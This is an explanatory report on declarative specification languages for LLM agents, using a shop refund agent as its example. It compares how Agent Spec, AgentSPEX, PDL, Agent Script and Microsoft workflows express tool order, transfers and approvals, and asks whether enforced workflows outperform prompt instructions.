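# Declarative specifications of LLM agents, and whether they make behaviour easier to verify and debug

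## What is an LLM agent, and what does it mean to describe one declaratively?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until the task is done. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also search a database, edit a file or pay out money, because ordinary software around the model carries out the actions it chooses. Before an agent can run, somebody has to describe its job, which actions it may take, in what order, and when it must stop and ask a person. Most developers write that description as instructions in English or as program code. Since about 2023 several research groups and companies have proposed a third form, the declarative specification, a file that lists the agent's instructions, tools, steps and limits as data that other software can read. They hope such a file makes it easier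 to predict what an agent will do, and to find out what went wrong when it did something else.

### The agent loop

Suppose a shop's support agent receives the message "Order 4471 arrived broken, I want my money back." Software sends the model the shop's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model can only produce text, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, a structured request such as `look_up_order(order_id=4471)`. The software runs the lookup, adds the result (a $64 kettle, delivered yesterday) to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The model then writes a second tool call, `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=64)`. The software issues the refund and sends the model a confirmation, and the model writes the customer a reply. The loop ends because the reply contains no tool call.

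*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A tool call in Codex is written in JSON, a common text format for data, and gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the tool `shell` and the command `cat README.md`. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. The runtime, which Bolin calls a "harness", is the software that reads the agent's description, calls the model and carries out its tool calls. It matters for what follows because the model's text can affect the world only through it. The Codex runtime sends the model a message describing which files and network connections it may use, and it also runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts them even if the model ignores the message. The sandbox covers only the shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to provide their own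 safeguards.

A workflow is the set of steps in a task and the permitted moves between them, often drawn as a graph. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" only for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Real systems mix the two. For example, the shop might let the model converse freely but fix the path that leads to a large refund.

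Agents can also pass work to each other or to a person, which is called a transfer (or handoff). OpenAI's toolkit for building agents presents a transfer to the model as a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a refund agent that other agents reach by calling `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The model therefore starts a transfer the same way it starts a lookup, through a tool call, and the runtime can detect and check both.

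### A refund agent in free text

Say the shop wants its agent to look up orders, issue refunds, obtain a person's approval for refunds above $100, and transfer billing disputes to a second agent. The quickest way to get there is a free-text prompt:

> You are the support assistant of an online shop. Look up the customer's order before you answer questions about it. Issue a refund if the customer is entitled to one. For refunds above $100, get approval from a member of staff first. If the customer disputes a charge, hand the conversation to the billing agent. Be friendly and brief.

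A new employee could work from this. It leaves a lot open all the same:

- Is the $100 limit per refund, per order or per customer? Two refunds of $75 on one order stay under it.
- What counts as approval? A customer may write "your manager already said yes".
- Does approval for $150 still hold if the amount turns out to be $180?
- What should the agent do if no member of staff answers?
- Can the billing agent issue refunds too, and does the approval rule bind it?
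- Must the agent look up the order before refunding it, or only before answering questions about it?

The model also may not follow the prompt, however well it is worded. If `issue_refund` accepts any amount, only the model's compliance with the prompt prevents a persuasive customer from getting a $500 refund.

### The same rule as code and as data

A programmer would put the approval rule into the refund tool itself:

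```python
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 100 and not staff_approves(order, amount):
        return "declined"
    return pay_out(order, amount)
```

If this function is the agent's only way to pay out money, no message from a customer gets a $150 refund past the member of staff. (Two refunds of $75 still go through. Code settles what the programmer thought of.)

A declarative specification could state the rule like this, in an invented notation that resembles the real ones:

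```yaml
tools:
  look_up_order: {}
  issue_refund:
    approval_required_if: amount > 100
transfers:
  billing_agent: the customer disputes a charge
```

This is YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. The file does nothing until a runtime reads `approval_required_if` and holds back the payment, which has the same effect as the Python function. The difference is that another program can open the file and list every tool that moves money, along with the condition on each, without running the agent. Getting the same list from arbitrary Python code can be hard, because the condition may sit in another file or depend on a value that exists only while the program runs. The last line of the specification is still English, and the model still has to judge whether a customer is disputing a charge or just complaining about one.

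The border between code and data is blurry in practice. The Python example in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* defines a triage agent by its name and a list of the agents it can transfer to, one for billing and one for refunds. This definition is a small declaration inside a program. *ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) compares two versions of a flight-change assistant, one in OpenAI's Python framework Swarm and one in the paper's own Agent Declarative Language. Both versions have much the same agents and tools, but the ADL version defines them in a YAML file instead of Python code and keeps the tools' implementation in a separate Python file.

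### What "declarative" means

The usual comparison is with SQL, the language for querying databases. The query `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE total > 100` states which rows the user wants, and the database software decides whether to find them by reading the whole table or using an index. Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, argues that programming with language models is now where data programming was before SQL, when programmers wrote their own code to step through records. Gong acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because an agent may behave differently with the same customer on different occasions, whereas a query returns the same rows whenever it runs on the same data.

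SQL did not stay purely declarative either. By the 1980s Oracle had added loops, variables and error handling in an extension, PL/SQL. Agent languages have changed in the same way, but faster. The Prompt Declaration Language, described in *PDL* (Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues, 2024), has `if`, `for` and `repeat`. ADL includes "flow agents", which follow a fixed list of steps with branches and retries, and which its designers, Zeng and Yan, describe as "less declarative". Being declarative is a matter of degree, and people in the field disagree about where to draw the line. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) defines branching nodes and workflows that can loop, yet Gong dismisses Oracle's specification as a configuration format without control flow. A workable test is whether a separate program can read the description as data, whatever constructs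 it contains.

A declarative specification also isn't necessarily enforced. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) applies the word "declarative" to three files of natural-language guidance included in its agent's prompt. The model can deviate from them, so in this report's terms they are a free-text prompt. Zeng and Yan compare Python and ADL versions of an assistant that turns English requests into computer commands. In the Python version, an `if` statement blocks a command unless the user types "yes". The ADL version is shorter and easier to read, but it constrains the model less because the confirmation is a numbered step in the prompt.

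The form of the description and whether software enforces it are separate choices. An experiment that compares an enforced specification with a prompt changes both at once, so if the specification performs better, the same rules written in plain Python might have done just as well.

### Three claims about specifications

People who favour specifications tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that specifications are easier to check, that they are easier to debug, and that agents built from them make fewer errors.

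Software can check a specification. For example, a program might test whether every path to a refund above $100 in the shop's workflow goes through approval. Simpler checks require little work beyond defining the format. Amini and colleagues give the examples of requiring a workflow to have a start node and an agent to contain a language model. A validator can test both before anything runs, but neither test shows whether the model will refund the right order.

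Debugging an agent means finding out why it did something wrong, such as refunding the wrong order, and fixing it. A direct way to test whether declarative specifications help is to give developers broken agents and time the repairs. Zeng and Yan say only that ADL "could ease" testing and debugging. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSPEX*, showed 23 people the same workflow in their own YAML language and in LangGraph, a popular Python framework. Participants generally found the YAML version more readable, but most would choose LangGraph for a complex workflow with many steps. The study collected opinions about reading and writing workflows, and did not ask participants to find faults. A specification language with its own runtime could also make debugging harder, because it adds another layer. Anthropic warns that agent frameworks often add layers that "obscure the underlying prompts"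 and so make agents harder to debug.

The claim about errors concerns the agent's behaviour on real tasks, where the effects of other changes can be mistaken for effects of the language. *Representing Prompting Patterns with PDL* (Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for IT compliance work that was first written in the Python framework CrewAI, then rebuilt in PDL with the same models and tools. Over roughly 200 tests per condition, the share of runs in which the agent never called its tool fell from 22.4% to 2.4% with GPT-4o, and from 53.5% to 35.4% with the small model Granite 3.2 8B, whose success rate rose fourfold. But the developers had also split the model's "think" step into two calls, one for reasoning and one for the tool request, and written a parser that repaired badly formatted requests. Both changes would be possible in ordinary Python. Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues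 argue that PDL is more convenient for the developer, because it made such changes easy and CrewAI made them difficult.

Gong's experiment of 1,200 runs on mathematics problems has a different weakness, because it scored its two arms differently. In one arm, a symbolic solver did the calculation and software verified the answer. In the other, the model worked alone, and the score recorded only whether it produced an answer, right or wrong. We therefore can't tell from the scores which arm made fewer errors. The experiment did show that structure can create new ways to fail. A model could score 100% working alone and 0% with the solver, because it failed to break the problem into the form the solver required.

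One of these claims can be true without the others being true. For example, the shop's agent could pass every check on its specification and still refuse refunds to half of the customers who deserve them.

### A short history

Companies were writing machine-readable workflows long before language models. The best-known notation, Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), appeared in 2004, and version 2.0 added rules for executing the diagrams in 2011. A BPMN diagram of the shop's refund process would have a box for the lookup, a diamond where the amount determines the route, and a separate lane for the staff member who approves refunds. People or conventional programs do the work in the boxes, whereas agent languages assign some of it to a language model.

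In October 2023, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM published an early proposal for describing LLM agents declaratively, *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents*. They objected that developers had to program each new agent design from scratch. In their framework, a user lists the agent's possible states, such as "thought", "action" and "observation", and writes a formula for their permitted order with the operators `next`, `until` and `or`. These operators come from linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events. Software corrects the model's output when it departs from the formula.

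PDL, also from IBM, followed in October 2024. Its designers complained that passing free text into and out of a model makes applications brittle, so PDL can check the model's output against a declared type. ADL, which two researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published in April 2025, was meant for customer-service staff who do not program.

Oracle's Open Agent Specification, from October 2025, was designed to let developers write an agent once and run it on any framework. Amini and colleagues ran the same specifications on four runtimes and found that the choice of runtime still mattered. On a test of factual questions, the single agent was most accurate on CrewAI, but it took 55% to 140% longer per question there than on the other runtimes. A second design, which used a fixed workflow, ran on only two of the four because CrewAI and AutoGen do not support that kind of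 workflow.

A team led by the University of Illinois released AgentSPEX in April 2026. Wang and colleagues designed it as an alternative to single long prompts, which leave the order of steps to the model, and to Python frameworks, which tie the workflow to program code. They treat formal verification mainly as a promising direction and give one worked example. Designers of other such languages also mostly set out to make agents easier to write, change or move, and offered checking and debugging as further benefits, except for Crouse and colleagues, whose main aim was guaranteed behaviour.

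The field has not settled on a standard, or even on distinct names. Nederveld (2026), in *Agent Definition Language (ADL)*, proposes a JSON format unrelated to Zeng and Yan's language of the same abbreviation. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It lets a tool have a `requires_confirmation` flag, but the flag is either on or off, so the shop would need another mechanism to express its $100 threshold. In August 2026, *PPDL* (2026) extended PDL with one new construct and, unlike PDL, treated a program as a probability distribution over the runs it could produce.

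## What can be written in an agent description language?

Every agent language lets an author write a prompt and name a tool. The shop's refund agent also needs a way to put the lookup before the payment, carry the order number from one to the other, hold back refunds above $100, and pass disputes to the billing agent. The languages differ in how much of this an author can write as data and how much is left to the model. Oracle's Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec) is a good starting point because its public definition is unusually detailed.

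### Components, types and references

An Agent Spec file consists of components. An agent, a tool, a model's connection settings and a step in a workflow are all components, each with an identifier, a type and properties that depend on the type. Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.2)* presents them as Python classes for ease of reading, but a real file is usually JSON or YAML and should contain no executable code. The shop's refund tool might look like this:

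```json
{
  "component_type": "ServerTool",
  "id": "issue_refund_tool",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund money to the customer",
  "requires_confirmation": true,
  "inputs": [
    {"title": "order_id", "type": "string"},
    {"title": "amount", "type": "number"}
  ],
  "outputs": [{"title": "receipt", "type": "string"}]
}
```

The code that moves the money is separate from the agent description. `ServerTool` means that this code runs in the same environment as the agent. Other types are for tools that run in the client's program, are called through a web address, or run on a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

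If the support agent and the billing agent both need this tool, the file defines it once and each agent refers to it with `{"$component_ref": "issue_refund_tool"}`. A change to `requires_confirmation` then applies to both agents. A file is invalid if two components share an identifier. References can also point outside the file, so a company can use a cheap model for testing and a better one for customers without copying the whole specification.

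Inputs and outputs have types from JSON Schema, a common standard for describing data. Some components also infer inputs from their own text, so a prompt containing `{{request}}` gets an input called `request`. When a runtime loads the file, it has to compare the inferred inputs and outputs with the declared ones, and reject the file if the names differ or the types can't be converted. For example, it would reject a file whose prompt contains `{{order_nr}}` when the declared input is `order_id`.

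The conversion rules are lenient, though. Any type converts to a string, true/false values convert to numbers and back, and decimals convert to integers. Oracle notes that the last conversion can lose the decimals. If a refund of $100.60 passes through an integer input before the approval test, it may arrive as 100, and a test for amounts above 100 would not flag it.

A file can also change meaning without anyone editing it. If it doesn't state which version of Agent Spec it follows, the latest version applies. Oracle's rules bar new features from patch releases, but its *Changelog* lists more than a dozen new features and four breaking changes for patch release 26.1.2.

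### Agents, flows and two kinds of edge

Agent Spec has two main ways to describe a task. An agent component has a prompt, a model and a list of tools, and the model decides which tool to call and when. A flow is a workflow with a fixed graph, which the runtime follows. Amini and colleagues describe flows as more deterministic and reliable but less flexible. A flow can run an agent as one of its steps, and an agent can have a flow as one of its tools. For example, the shop could let the model chat freely and give it a single refund tool, which is a flow that does the lookup, approval and payment in a fixed order.

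Version 26.1.2 has 14 types of node. An `LlmNode` sends the model a single prompt, an `AgentNode` runs a whole conversation, and an `InputMessageNode` waits for a person to write something. Others call web services, repeat a flow for each item in a list, run flows in parallel or catch errors. A `ToolNode` runs one particular tool. If that tool is `issue_refund`, the payment happens whenever the flow reaches the node, whereas putting `issue_refund` in an agent's tool list means the payment happens when the model calls the tool.

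Two kinds of edge connect the nodes. A control edge determines which node may run next, and a data edge determines which output fills which input. An example in Oracle's *How to Develop a Flow with Conditional Branches* shows why they are separate. A model writes code, a second step reviews it, and the process repeats until the code is ready. A branching node has a control edge labelled "yes" to the end of the flow and another labelled "no" back to the code-writing node. Data edges carry the code to the reviewer, to the end node as the final output, and back to the code-writing node so that the model can improve on its previous attempt. If there were only one kind of edge, the edge from the code-writing node to the end node could mean that the flow stops after the first draft.

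Several data edges can lead to the same input, which then takes its value from the node that ran last. This is convenient in loops but risky elsewhere. For example, if both the customer's message and the order record feed the payment's `amount`, the shop pays whichever figure came last. Authors can also leave out data edges altogether, in which case nodes share variables by name and a later output overwrites an earlier one with the same name.

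The `BranchingNode` can't compare numbers, so it can't apply the refund agent's $100 limit by itself. It looks up a value in a table, such as "yes" for the approval path and "no" for direct payment, and sends anything else down a path called `default`. The author therefore needs a tool that does the comparison and returns "yes" or "no". The graph then shows an approval path, but the $100 figure is in code outside the specification. The author also has to make `default` lead to approval, or a tool that returns "Yes" with a capital letter could send a large refund straight to payment.

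Amini and colleagues write that validation ensures workflows are "syntactically and logically correct before execution". Oracle's rules are mostly about form. Two control edges may not leave the same branch of a node, and two end nodes may not give the same output different types. A flow that pays before looking up the order breaks no such rule, as long as the payment takes its inputs from the customer's message.

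### What the model sees at each step

Fixing the order of steps leaves open how much of the earlier conversation the model sees at each one. AgentSPEX, the YAML language from the University of Illinois, makes this an explicit choice. A file has a name, a goal, optional settings such as the model and the permitted tools, and a list of operations that run from top to bottom. Part of the shop's agent could read:

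```yaml
workflow:
  - task:
      instruction: "Find the order number in this message: {{message}}"
      save_as: "order_id"
  - call:
      module: "modules/check_order.yaml"
      parameters:
        order_id: "{{order_id}}"
      save_as: "order_facts"
  - task:
      instruction: "Decide what refund is due, given: {{order_facts}}"
      save_as: "decision"
```

A `task` starts a fresh conversation. The model that decides on the refund sees its instruction and the contents of `order_facts`, and nothing of what the customer wrote. A `step`, by contrast, continues an existing conversation with all its earlier turns and tool results. Wang and colleagues recommend `task` for passing on one specific result and `step` for reasoning over several rounds of tool use. The choice also affects how easily a customer can manipulate the agent. If the decision were a `step` in the same conversation as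 the customer's message, the claim "your manager already said yes" would be in front of the model when it decides. With a `task`, the claim gets there only if an earlier operation copies it into a variable. (That can happen. `order_id` holds whatever the first model wrote, which may be more than a number.)

The `call` operation runs another file as a submodule and stores the value it returns. Authors can also register a workflow as a tool, and the model then chooses whether to run it. The language has `if` and `switch` for branches, `for_each` for lists, `while` for loops with a limited number of rounds, and operations for setting variables, running things in parallel and asking the user for input.

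The runtime enforces the order of the operations, but each `task` or `step` is a small agent loop. If the shop allows both `look_up_order` and `issue_refund` in a single `task`, the model can call them in either order.

In Agent Spec, by contrast, the nodes of a flow and the agents inside it share one conversation history. Oracle warns developers not to rely on sub-agents to keep information separate, because a sub-agent that calls a remote model may forward everything to that model.

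Agent Script, Salesforce's language for customer-service and employee agents, rebuilds the prompt on every turn. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, explains that an arrow (`->`) introduces logic, which the runtime executes, and a vertical bar (`|`) marks text for the model:

```
instructions:->
   | Help the customer with their order.
   if @variables.order_id != "":
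      | Their order ID is {!@variables.order_id}.
   else:
      | Ask them for their order ID.
```

The runtime processes this from top to bottom and collects the text whose conditions are true. If the customer has given an order number, the model receives the first two lines of text but not the third. A free-text prompt would contain both cases and rely on the model to pick the right one.

Wang and colleagues compared eight approaches to building agents on three criteria they chose themselves, none of which concerns permissions or approvals. They credited only AgentSPEX with full control over context through variables, rating IBM's PDL "partial" and giving Zeng and Yan's ADL a cross. They did not include Agent Script in the comparison.

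### Who chooses the next tool

PayPal's pipeline language has a single statement that hands the choice of tool to the model. Daunis (2025), in *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows*, defines a pipeline with a short grammar, whose core is:

```
P ::= (empty) | S; P
S ::= setValue(v, e)
    | forEach(list, item, P)
    | when(C, P_true, P_false)
    | function(f, args)
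    | toolRequest(llm)
    | addMessage(M) | addResponse(R) | return()
```

A pipeline `P` is either empty or a statement `S` followed by another pipeline. `v` is a variable, `e` is an expression, and `C` is a condition. In practice, developers write pipelines in an ordinary programming language, and a compiler turns them into JSON that runtimes in Java, Python or Go can execute.

Daunis gives exact rules for two of the statements, so someone who knows the current values of all variables, written σ, can work out what either statement will do. The statement `setValue(v, e)` replaces σ with σ[v ↦ eval(e, σ)], which is the same set of values except that `v` now holds the value of `e`. The statement `when(C, P_true, P_false)` continues with `P_true` if `C` is true under σ and with `P_false` otherwise.

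`toolRequest` has no such rule. When a pipeline reaches it, the runtime starts an agent loop in which the model picks from the available tools. Daunis writes that the semantics "ensure deterministic execution", which is true of the statements around the model but not of a run that contains a `toolRequest`. One of the paper's examples provides tools for search, the shopping cart and checkout, adds the message "Find products under $50", and calls `toolRequest("gpt-4o")`. No statement in that pipeline prevents the model from calling the checkout tool.

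The alternative to `toolRequest` is `function`, which the pipeline itself calls with arguments written by the author. A shop that wants every refund to begin with a lookup would use `function` for the lookup. A reviewer can find every place where the model picks the tool by searching the file for `toolRequest`.

A fixed branch can still depend on the model's wording. In another of Daunis's examples, the pipeline calls the model and then processes a checkout if the variable `toolResponse` contains "checkout". If that variable holds free text, the reply "the customer is not ready for checkout" would also trigger a checkout.

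Agent Script has the same division, and extends it to each argument of a tool. The `run` command executes an action as soon as the logic reaches it, whereas a separate list contains the actions that the model may choose. The shop's refund could appear in that list as:

```
refund: @actions.issue_refund
   description: "Refund the customer's order"
   with order_id=@variables.order_id
   with amount=...
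   available when @variables.is_verified == True
```

The model decides whether to issue a refund, but it can't choose which order to refund, because the runtime takes the order number from a variable. The three dots let the model fill in the amount from the conversation. The last line hides the tool from the model until the customer's identity is confirmed.

That last condition is only as reliable as whatever sets `is_verified`. In Shrivastava's example, a verification action sets it. Agent Script also has a utility that lets the model fill variables from the conversation, which is harmless for an email address. If a developer used it for `is_verified`, customers would be able to pass the check by claiming to be verified.

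The same example shows that editing the file can affect a prompt and a condition differently. It states the identity rule twice, once as an `available when` condition and once as a sentence in the agent's global instructions, "Always verify the customer's identity before sharing any order details." An Agent Script file divides the agent's work into topics, such as order status or returns, and a topic's own system instructions replace the global ones. So a developer who writes new system instructions to give the returns topic a more formal tone also removes the identity sentence there, perhaps without noticing, but leaves the condition in place.

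In ADL the author makes the choice for each agent, by defining it as a flow agent or giving it a prompt.

### Transfers and approvals

Transfers between agents are fairly easy to write as data. In Agent Spec, a group of agents called a Swarm has a first agent, which talks to the customer, and a list of one-way pairs. The pair (support, billing) lets the support agent contact the billing agent, but the billing agent can't start a task for support without the reverse pair. The `handoff` setting controls how an agent can involve another. With "never", the support agent asks a question, waits and relays the answer. With "optional", it may also pass the whole conversation over, and with "always" that is the only way to involve another agent. The specification limits which transfers are possible, but when one happens depends on the model's output.

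Agent Script also lets the author specify when a transition happens. A `transition to` in the logic takes effect as soon as its condition is true, while one in the model's list of actions takes effect only when the model chooses it. Both are one-way, but a separate form sends the conversation to another topic and returns when that topic is finished.

Support for approvals is less developed. Oracle added `requires_confirmation` for single tools in version 26.1.0 and for groups of tools in 26.1.2. It is an on/off flag, so it can't express the $100 limit, and no field specifies who has to confirm. According to Oracle's *Agent Spec Reference Sheet*, the flag means that the runtime should require "user approval". The user of the shop's agent is the customer, who would approve their own refund. The full specification uses "user/operator", which could include a member of staff. Agents also have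 a `human_in_the_loop` setting, but Oracle leaves its implementation to each runtime.

AgentSPEX has no approval operation, so an author would have to build one from `input` and `if`. Daunis lists human confirmation of critical actions among the system's safety measures, but the grammar has no statement for it. A developer would presumably write it as a function.

### The refund agent as a Microsoft workflow

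Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has most of what the shop needs. Its YAML workflows, described in *Declarative Workflows*, can compare numbers in a condition and require approval for a single function call. The sketch of the refund agent below combines documented actions and omits the messages that tell the customer the outcome.

```yaml
kind: Workflow
trigger:
  kind: OnConversationStart
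  id: refund_workflow
  actions:
    - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
      id: read_request
      agent:
        name: IntakeAgent
      conversationId: =System.ConversationId
      input:
        externalLoop:
          when: =IsBlank(Local.Request.orderId)
      output:
        responseObject: Local.Request

    - kind: If
      id: route_dispute
      condition: =Local.Request.isDispute
      then:
        - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
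          agent:
            name: BillingAgent
          conversationId: =System.ConversationId
        - kind: EndWorkflow

    - kind: InvokeFunctionTool
      id: look_up_order
      functionName: LookUpOrder
      arguments:
        orderId: =Local.Request.orderId
      output:
        result: Local.Order

    - kind: InvokeAzureAgent
      id: decide_refund
      agent:
        name: RefundAgent
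      input:
        arguments:
          order: =Local.Order
          complaint: =Local.Request.complaint
      output:
        responseObject: Local.Decision

    - kind: ConditionGroup
      id: pay_refund
      conditions:
        - condition: =Local.Decision.amount > 100
          id: large_refund
          actions:
            - kind: InvokeFunctionTool
              functionName: IssueRefund
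              requireApproval: true
              arguments:
                orderId: =Local.Request.orderId
                amount: =Local.Decision.amount
        - condition: =Local.Decision.amount > 0
          id: small_refund
          actions:
            - kind: InvokeFunctionTool
              functionName: IssueRefund
              arguments:
                orderId: =Local.Request.orderId
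                amount: =Local.Decision.amount
```

The opening lines start the workflow when a conversation begins. Everything under `actions` then runs in the order written. The runtime evaluates any value that begins with `=` as an expression. Names that begin with `Local` are the workflow's own variables.

- `read_request` runs a model-driven agent that talks to the customer. The `externalLoop` lines keep it going while the order number is blank. The developer has to set this agent up to return structured data with the fields `orderId`, `isDispute` and `complaint`, which the runtime stores in `Local.Request`.
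- `route_dispute` reads one of those fields. If it is true, the billing agent takes over the conversation and the workflow ends, so a disputed charge never reaches the payment actions. The model decided whether this was a dispute, and the runtime does the rest.
- `look_up_order` calls the lookup function directly. No model can skip it, and no refund can come before it.
- `decide_refund` gives a second agent the order record and the complaint, and stores the amount that it proposes. Zero means no refund.
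- `pay_refund` tests its conditions from top to bottom and acts on the first that is true. A proposal of $150 therefore goes to `large_refund`, where `requireApproval` holds back the call. A proposal of $64 fails the first test, passes the second and goes through without approval.

This settles some of the questions that the free-text prompt left open, but not all. The limit applies to each refund, and the lookup always comes first. Approval applies to a call whose amount is already fixed, so approving a $150 refund can't result in a payment of $180. However, a customer can still open a second conversation and claim another $75 on the same order, and the file has no instruction for when nobody answers the approval request.

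Some of the safeguards on refunds are outside the YAML file. The workflow refers to `RefundAgent` by name, but the agent's instructions are in Microsoft's cloud service. The C# program that starts the workflow can also give agents functions to call on their own. If a developer included `IssueRefund`, `RefundAgent` could pay out $500 without going through `pay_refund`, and the YAML would be unchanged. Microsoft describes `requireApproval` as "user approval", much as Oracle does, so the surrounding program has to send the request to staff rather than to the customer.

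This workflow runs only in the C# version of the framework, although Microsoft lists portability among the benefits of such workflows. The Python version uses a different file structure and has no `InvokeFunctionTool`. Microsoft recommends ordinary code for complex custom logic.

### What each language makes explicit

In the table, "explicit" means that software can read the item as data. The runtime does not necessarily enforce it, as Oracle's confirmation flag shows. The last column lists where an author still writes instructions in ordinary language for the model to interpret.

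| Language | Order of steps | Data | Tools and permissions | Transfers | Approvals | Natural-language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Spec | Control edges in flows; the model chooses in agents | Typed inputs and outputs, data edges | Tool list for each agent; optional lists of permitted web addresses | One-way pairs of agents | On/off flag for a tool or group of tools | System prompts, prompt templates, tool descriptions |
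| AgentSPEX | List of operations, branches, loops | Named variables; `task` or `step` sets the history | List of enabled tools; limit on tool calls | `call` to another workflow | Author builds them from `input` and `if` | The goal and each operation's instruction |
| PayPal's language | Statements, `when`, `forEach` | Variables, typed tool parameters | Tools that the pipeline makes available to the model | No statement for them | No statement for them | Messages and tool descriptions |
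| PDL | `if`, `for`, `repeat` | Variables; types for the model's output | Author's own code | No construct for them | No construct for them | Prompt text |
| ADL | Steps in flow agents | Little control over what the model sees | Tools listed in YAML, with their code in Python | Between agents in the file | A step in the prompt | Agents' prompts, including numbered steps |
| Agent Script | Logic after `->`, `run` | Variables; the model fills arguments marked `...` | `available when` conditions | `transition to`, or delegation with return | On/off flag for an action (`require_user_confirmation`) | Text after a vertical bar, topic and action descriptions |
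| Microsoft's workflows | List of actions, conditions, loops, jumps | Named variables and expressions | Functions by name; agents' own tools are outside the file | Calls to another agent by name | `requireApproval` on a tool call (C# only) | Stored with the agents, outside the file |

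## Does a workflow work better when software enforces it than when the prompt describes it?

The prompt instruction "get approval from a member of staff first" and the specification line `requireApproval: true` state nearly the same rule, but software enforces only the second, whatever the model writes. How much enforcement improves an agent depends on the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. In the experiments so far, it works best for rules that software can check using its own records, such as a record of whether a step has already run. The effect of enforcement on the quality of answers and conversations is much less clear, and in one comparison of 1,200 conversations the enforced version did worse.

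### Four ways a rule can bind

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes the usual case against relying on the prompt to apply rules, although writing them there is the easiest method. The model follows each instruction only with some probability, and in a long prompt the instructions compete for its attention. Small failure rates also add up. If a model followed each of ten rules 98% of the time, independently, it would follow all ten in only about 82% of conversations.

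A runtime can enforce the order of steps instead, as the shop's Microsoft workflow does with the lookup. To do this, it has to detect when each step is finished, and *StateGate* (2026) criticizes workflow frameworks for leaving this "to the agent's self-report". The criticism applies to a step such as checking whether the customer's photo shows a broken kettle, which ends when the model reports that it has checked. The lookup ends when the order system returns a record, so it doesn't depend on the model's report.

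The runtime can also limit which tools it offers the model, as Agent Script does with `available when`. In Shrivastava's example, `available when` also hides the move to the order-status topic until the customer has confirmed their identity. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a related system, SOP-Agent, which turns a written operating procedure into a decision graph and restricts the agent's actions at each point in it. Limiting the tools can prevent a wrong call, but it can't make the model call the right tool, so a model that has the refund tool may still never use it.

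Finally, software can restrict the text that the model produces. An early example shows that this restriction can apply to very little of the text.

### The decoding monitor of 2023

In their framework for describing agents with temporal formulas, Crouse and colleagues enforced the formula with what they called a decoding monitor. A common agent design, ReAct, alternates between written reasoning and tool use. In a lightly simplified version of their notation, it looks like this:

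```
(next Question
      (until (next Thought Action ActionInput Observation)
             FinalThought)
      Answer)
```

The agent starts from a question and repeats a cycle of thought, action, input for the action and observation. When it writes a final thought, the cycle ends and it gives its answer. The model writes a label in square brackets before each part. From the formula, software builds a finite-state machine, which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them. The agent then runs in a loop:

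1. The model writes a chunk of text. It stops at a set length, or when it reaches a label reserved for the outside world, such as the one for an observation.
2. The monitor splits the chunk at the labels and compares each move with the state machine.
3. If it finds a forbidden move, it discards the text from that point on. It then adds the longest opening that all the permitted labels have in common, and the model continues from there.

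Suppose the model has written a thought and starts a second one when it should write an action. Only the action label is allowed next, so the monitor adds the whole label and the model has to continue with an action. After an observation, the model may write either another thought or its final thought. Those two labels share only their opening bracket, so the monitor adds the bracket and the model generates the rest of the label.

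Crouse and colleagues corrected text after the fact because many of the best models were available only through companies' online services. Controlling every word fragment as the model chooses it would have meant constant communication with the provider. (FLAP, a 2024 system that *PolicyGuide* also lists, does enforce workflows by constraining the model's choices during generation.)

The monitor guarantees only the order of the labels, not the content that follows them. If the shop gave each tool its own label, a payment could never come before a lookup. The model also couldn't put an invented order record under the observation label, since the environment writes that part. But the refund amount would be free text, so the monitor would accept $500 as well as $64.

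The experiments can't show whether the monitor helped, because every agent ran inside the framework. Using the model Llama-2-70b, the team's new agent design, PASS, scored 34.7% on HotpotQA and 57.8% on TriviaQA, two tests of factual questions. ReAct scored 28.7% and 44.1%. Without its step for summarising search results, PASS scored 25.7% and 45.2%, so the summaries account for its lead. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no agent loop, beat PASS on both tests and on a set of mathematics problems.

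### Which refund failures each method can prevent

The table shows what each method can do about some of the shop's possible failures. "Prevents" holds only if the author wrote the rule correctly and there is no other way to pay out money.

| Failure | Text in the prompt | Order imposed by the runtime | Limited tool list | Restricted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays before looking up the order | Rarer | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents, if each tool has its own label |
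| Pays $150 without approval | Rarer | Prevents | Prevents, if the tool on offer is capped at $100 | No effect |
| Agrees to a refund, then forgets to pay it | Rarer | Prevents | No effect | Depends on the formula |
| Requests a refund without an order number | Rarer | Prevents, if the runtime fills in the number | No effect | Prevents, if the format requires a number |
| Pays $75 twice on one order | Rarer, if the prompt mentions it | No effect, unless a step adds up earlier refunds | No effect, unless the tool disappears after one payment | No effect |
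| Refuses a customer who deserves a refund | Rarer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Falsely tells a customer that the money is on its way | Rarer | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Instructions in the prompt can make every failure in the table less common, but they can't rule any of them out. The other methods can rule out some failures, but they can't prevent bad judgements or false statements. Enforcement will therefore help a lot if an agent's mistakes are mostly refunds paid too early, but very little if it mostly misjudges complaints.

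### The AgentSPEX benchmarks

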